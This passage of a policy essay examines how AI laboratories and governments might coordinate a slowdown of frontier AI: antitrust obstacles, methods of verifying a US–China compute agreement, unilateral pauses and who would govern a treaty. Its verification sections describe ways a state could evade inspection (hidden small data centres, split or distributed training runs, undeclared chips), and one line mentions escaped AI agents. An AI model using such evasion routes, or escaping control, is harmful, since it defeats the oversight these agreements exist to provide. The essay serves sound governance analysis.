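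The export controls give China a reason to negotiate, because the United States could offer to relax them. If it will not relax them under any agreement, China gains only protection from a shared danger by signing. That may be enough if Chinese leaders believe in the danger, but a warning from an American company that profits from its lead is unlikely to convince them.

### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

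American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and customers who lose money because of one can sue for three times their losses. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed, mostly on 12 September, to slow down, and that this would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

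The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work and asked the government to support a global effort. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to one company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

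The companies say that slowing down works only if their rivals do it too, but agreeing with rivals to slow down can get them sued.

The plaintiffs may struggle to win this case. Courts do not usually infer an illegal agreement just because competitors say or do similar things, and public praise for an essay from four executives falls short of one. The plaintiffs also have to show that they got less for their money, at a time when METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

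A detailed pact on how fast to train models would be much riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would make a similar argument.

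Amodei had expected this problem. He wrote that the government should mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them, and asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption. One pointed to industries' long history of using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the big developers had shown they lacked the right incentives, and preferred regulation. Many would welcome guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One of them doubted that today's agencies would handle the job well.

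In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise thinks that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Under existing law, the companies could probably share methods for testing models or warn each other about escaped agents. But an agreement to release models later restricts what customers can buy, so somebody with public authority needs to approve it.

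That authority also matters for accountability, because if four companies privately settled how fast AI should advance, they would be deciding for everyone else with no forum to question the decision. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock-market listing, which went ahead on 19 November.

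Congress could avoid both problems by enacting the waiting period that Amodei now asks for, or another speed limit. The companies would then obey a rule instead of making a pact, and legislators would have to defend the rule to voters. Restraining Chinese developers as well would take an agreement between governments.

### How could one country check another?

Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of superintelligence, surveyed verification methods. They found that many of the best technical solutions do not exist yet, but they remain hopeful because governments can often compensate by giving inspectors more access.

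Suppose that the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs. Each government would first declare where its large data centres are, how much electricity they can use and which chips they hold. The other would check this list against satellite photographs. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a town, so its power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide. But a photograph cannot show whether the chips inside are training a model, answering customers' questions or mining bitcoin, and a smaller site inside an old factory might go unnoticed. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq, where they visited declared sites throughout the 1980s but missed a secret weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991.

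Inspectors could look for undeclared data centres by counting chips. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so inspectors could compare its production and sales records with the chips that each country reports. A large shortfall would suggest a hidden data centre. But many chips have already been sold, some of them to smugglers. China would have to admit to holding smuggled chips before anyone could count them, and it probably would not do so without a promise of amnesty. Chinese factories also make chips for Huawei, and foreign inspectors have no independent record of how many. Even a complete count would not show how the chips were being used.

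Inspectors would therefore need to go inside. They could match serial numbers to the declared list and examine how the chips are connected, because training a large model requires very fast links among thousands of chips, while answering customers' queries does not. They could also leave behind sealed cameras and instruments that measure traffic between the machines. Both governments would worry that inspectors might steal models or trade secrets. Inspections can also be too infrequent. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty that expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each make 18 visits a year. Chips are easier to move between visits than missile silos, since a truck can carry off hundreds of them in a night.

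How much inspectors have to find depends on where the governments set the limit. The number of calculations needed to train a model determines how many chips it takes to finish in about three months. The estimates below assume Nvidia's H100, an older but still common chip, running at about 40 per cent of its maximum speed.

| Calculations in the training run | Chips needed | Electricity needed | For comparison |
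|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | About 30,000 | About 40 megawatts | Threshold in California and New York law |
| 10²⁵ | About 3,000 | About 4 megawatts | Threshold for the EU's strictest duties |
| 10²⁴ | About 300 | About 0.4 megawatts | Limit in MIRI's proposed treaty |

A satellite could plausibly find a new 40-megawatt site, but a 0.4-megawatt site could fit inside an ordinary office building. A stricter limit therefore makes the agreement safer but much harder to verify.

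To check that a declared data centre stays under the limit, inspectors need some record of what its chips did. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested having chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would submit an account of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the run to see whether they got the same results. A developer could not easily invent an account that passed this test. But it could still split its work among several runs that each stayed below the limit, or train its model on a stronger model's outputs, and it would not report work done on hidden chips.

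Whistleblowers can reveal what instruments miss, such as a secret project or an order to falsify records. A large project needs many engineers, and any of them might talk. Inspectors could interview staff privately, and an agreement could promise whistleblowers rewards and asylum. But they may still face severe punishment. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed Israel's nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A Chinese engineer would have good reason to expect punishment at least as harsh, so this method would probably uncover American cheating more often than Chinese cheating. The US Senate would object to that imbalance, though China might not.

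No single method would catch every violation, but a government that cheated would have to evade all the methods. If satellites, chip records and whistleblowers each independently had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret project within a year, the project would have a one in eight chance of staying hidden for that year. But a government that is good at hiding buildings is probably good at silencing engineers too, so the project's real chance of staying hidden would be higher.

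### Will verification become harder?

Inspectors also have to find a violation before the violator benefits from it. In nuclear negotiations, "breakout time" is how long a country would need to build a weapon after it starts cheating, and the 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep this at a year or more. For AI, breakout time depends on how far the permitted models are from dangerous ones. If AI is speeding up its own development, a secret project could cover that distance faster each year, and an inspection system fast enough for 2026 might be too slow for 2028.

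Better training methods also make a fixed limit on training calculations less effective over time. If developers need only a quarter as many calculations for the same result as they did the year before, in three years a run of 10²⁴ calculations will produce what takes 64 times as many today. A limit that keeps models safe now would by then allow developers to train something close to a present frontier model on a few hundred chips. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered computers owned by universities and small companies, which nobody could inspect without intruding on a great many people.

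Rivals could instead restrict the research that makes training more efficient. But research leaves far less physical evidence than a data centre, and no one can recall published ideas or model weights that have already been downloaded. Developers are also learning to train one model across several distant sites, which would let a rival that cheats avoid building one conspicuous data centre.

Verification also gets harder with time, because the world's stock of chips is growing and China is trying to make more of its own. Today most advanced chips come from a few factories outside China and sit in large data centres. A government that wants a verifiable agreement has a strong reason to start counting chips now, even if it has not decided what to limit. Registering chips would cost little compared with buying them and would be useful under almost any later agreement.

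### Who stops first?

Before the United States and China can verify an agreement, each has to believe that the other is serious about making one. Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research and development first, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate as hard as it can. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years. The American lead is much shorter than that, so an American slowdown alone would not be enough.

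Amodei disagrees about the pause and seems to expect more from domestic measures. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the objection that China will catch up by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with this answer but thinks even the standards Anthropic wants other companies to copy are woefully inadequate.

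During the Cold War, one side sometimes showed restraint first, with mixed results. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after 18 months. The pause still helped verification, because in 1986 Gorbachev let American scientists install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, which showed that the Soviet Union would accept foreign monitors on its territory.

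These cases suggest how a state might make its restraint credible. China would have little reason to believe a promise to slow down, but it could observe American data centres standing idle, especially if Chinese experts could visit them. A law would be more convincing than a presidential statement, which a president can reverse overnight. An American pause would also need a published end date and conditions for extending it. Without them, American companies would fear having to hold back indefinitely, and Chinese officials could wait to see how much they gained without offering anything in return.

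A country that is ahead risks less by restraining itself first. Even so, a pause of a few months could erase most of the American lead in models. The lead in chips would remain, and would let American developers speed up again if China did not respond. The American government could reduce the risk by starting with a smaller step, such as opening one data centre to Chinese inspectors.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere and the Americans would give up their bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted inspections. Neither government trusted the other enough to go first, and the plan failed. An American offer to discuss limits on AI only after China accepts a permanent American lead would probably fail for the same reason.

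### Whom would an agreement answer to?

Proposals for joint restraint differ in who would write the rules and who could challenge them.

| Design | Who would set the limits | Who could question them | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | The member governments | Their own voters, legislatures and courts | China is outside it, as are most of the world's people |
| US–China deal | Two governments | Each other, and Congress and voters on the American side | Every other country |
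| Treaty halting superintelligence | Member states, led by the United States and China | Other members, using inspectors' findings | States that refuse to join |
| United Nations body | UN members | Other governments | Little power over the United States or China |

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny its adversaries access to them, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes. At home, governments would require independent tests of the most powerful models and could block those that posed an unacceptable risk. This design would be the easiest to make accountable because the coalition's members already have elections and courts.

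Existing attempts at joint restraint are weak. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. No institution can judge whether a signatory has kept its word, so the Paris Call does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability.

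Jordan Ryan, a former United Nations official, thinks Amodei made an important argument for giving governments power over dangerous models. But in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects to relying on such a coalition because most of the people a catastrophe would harm would have no voice in it. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, estimated that 72 per cent of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024. That figure includes India, so a coalition that admitted India would represent many more people, though still not a majority.

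Supporters of a coalition can reply that including a dictatorship would not give its people a voice either, since a Chinese diplomat would speak for the Party. This is a fair answer for China, but not for a poor democracy whose government was never invited because it has no AI industry.

A deal between the United States and China would leave out even more governments, but it would cover nearly all frontier developers, which no other small group could do. The two countries have made one modest agreement of this kind. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they included no way to verify compliance. A binding treaty would need approval from two-thirds of the US Senate, so American legislators could question and reject it, while no independent Chinese body could do the same. Other countries would benefit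 if the two governments made AI safer, but would suffer if they agreed to share control of the technology between themselves.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, have written a fuller proposal, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence while leaving current, safe AI applications in use. Members would ban dangerous research and training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, and register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit. The researchers believe that the system would work technically if governments adopted it now, but they accept that the political will does not exist and that new methods of AI development could undermine the system.

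The halt would last until AI development could continue without catastrophic risks, and somebody would have to decide when that was. If Washington and Beijing decided, they could end the halt when it suited both. If every member had a veto, one nervous government could prolong it forever and deny sick people treatments AI might have helped discover. The same officials would also hold detailed information about who owns the world's computers. A treaty strong enough to stop superintelligence would therefore need its own courts, auditors and appeals, or it would create a new power that answers to very few people.

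The United Nations has the widest membership. On 23 November its secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The General Assembly had already created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel can only assess evidence, not inspect data centres. The United States and China can each veto any binding Security Council decision, so a UN body could restrain them only as far as they agreed to it. It would still give other governments a place to question them in public, which most now lack.

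Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the country's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a global agreement on AI safety in 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports the effort. The G20's members, which include the United States, China and India, have about two-thirds of the world's people, but its decisions do not bind them.

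All of these designs give foreigners a voice only through governments. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes letting people decide more directly, through a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. There was a small precedent in 2021, when organisers chose 100 people from around the world by lottery to discuss climate change and present their conclusions at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Governments were free to ignore those conclusions and mostly did. They could ignore an assembly on AI too, unless the United States and China agreed in advance to respond publicly to its recommendations and explain any they rejected.
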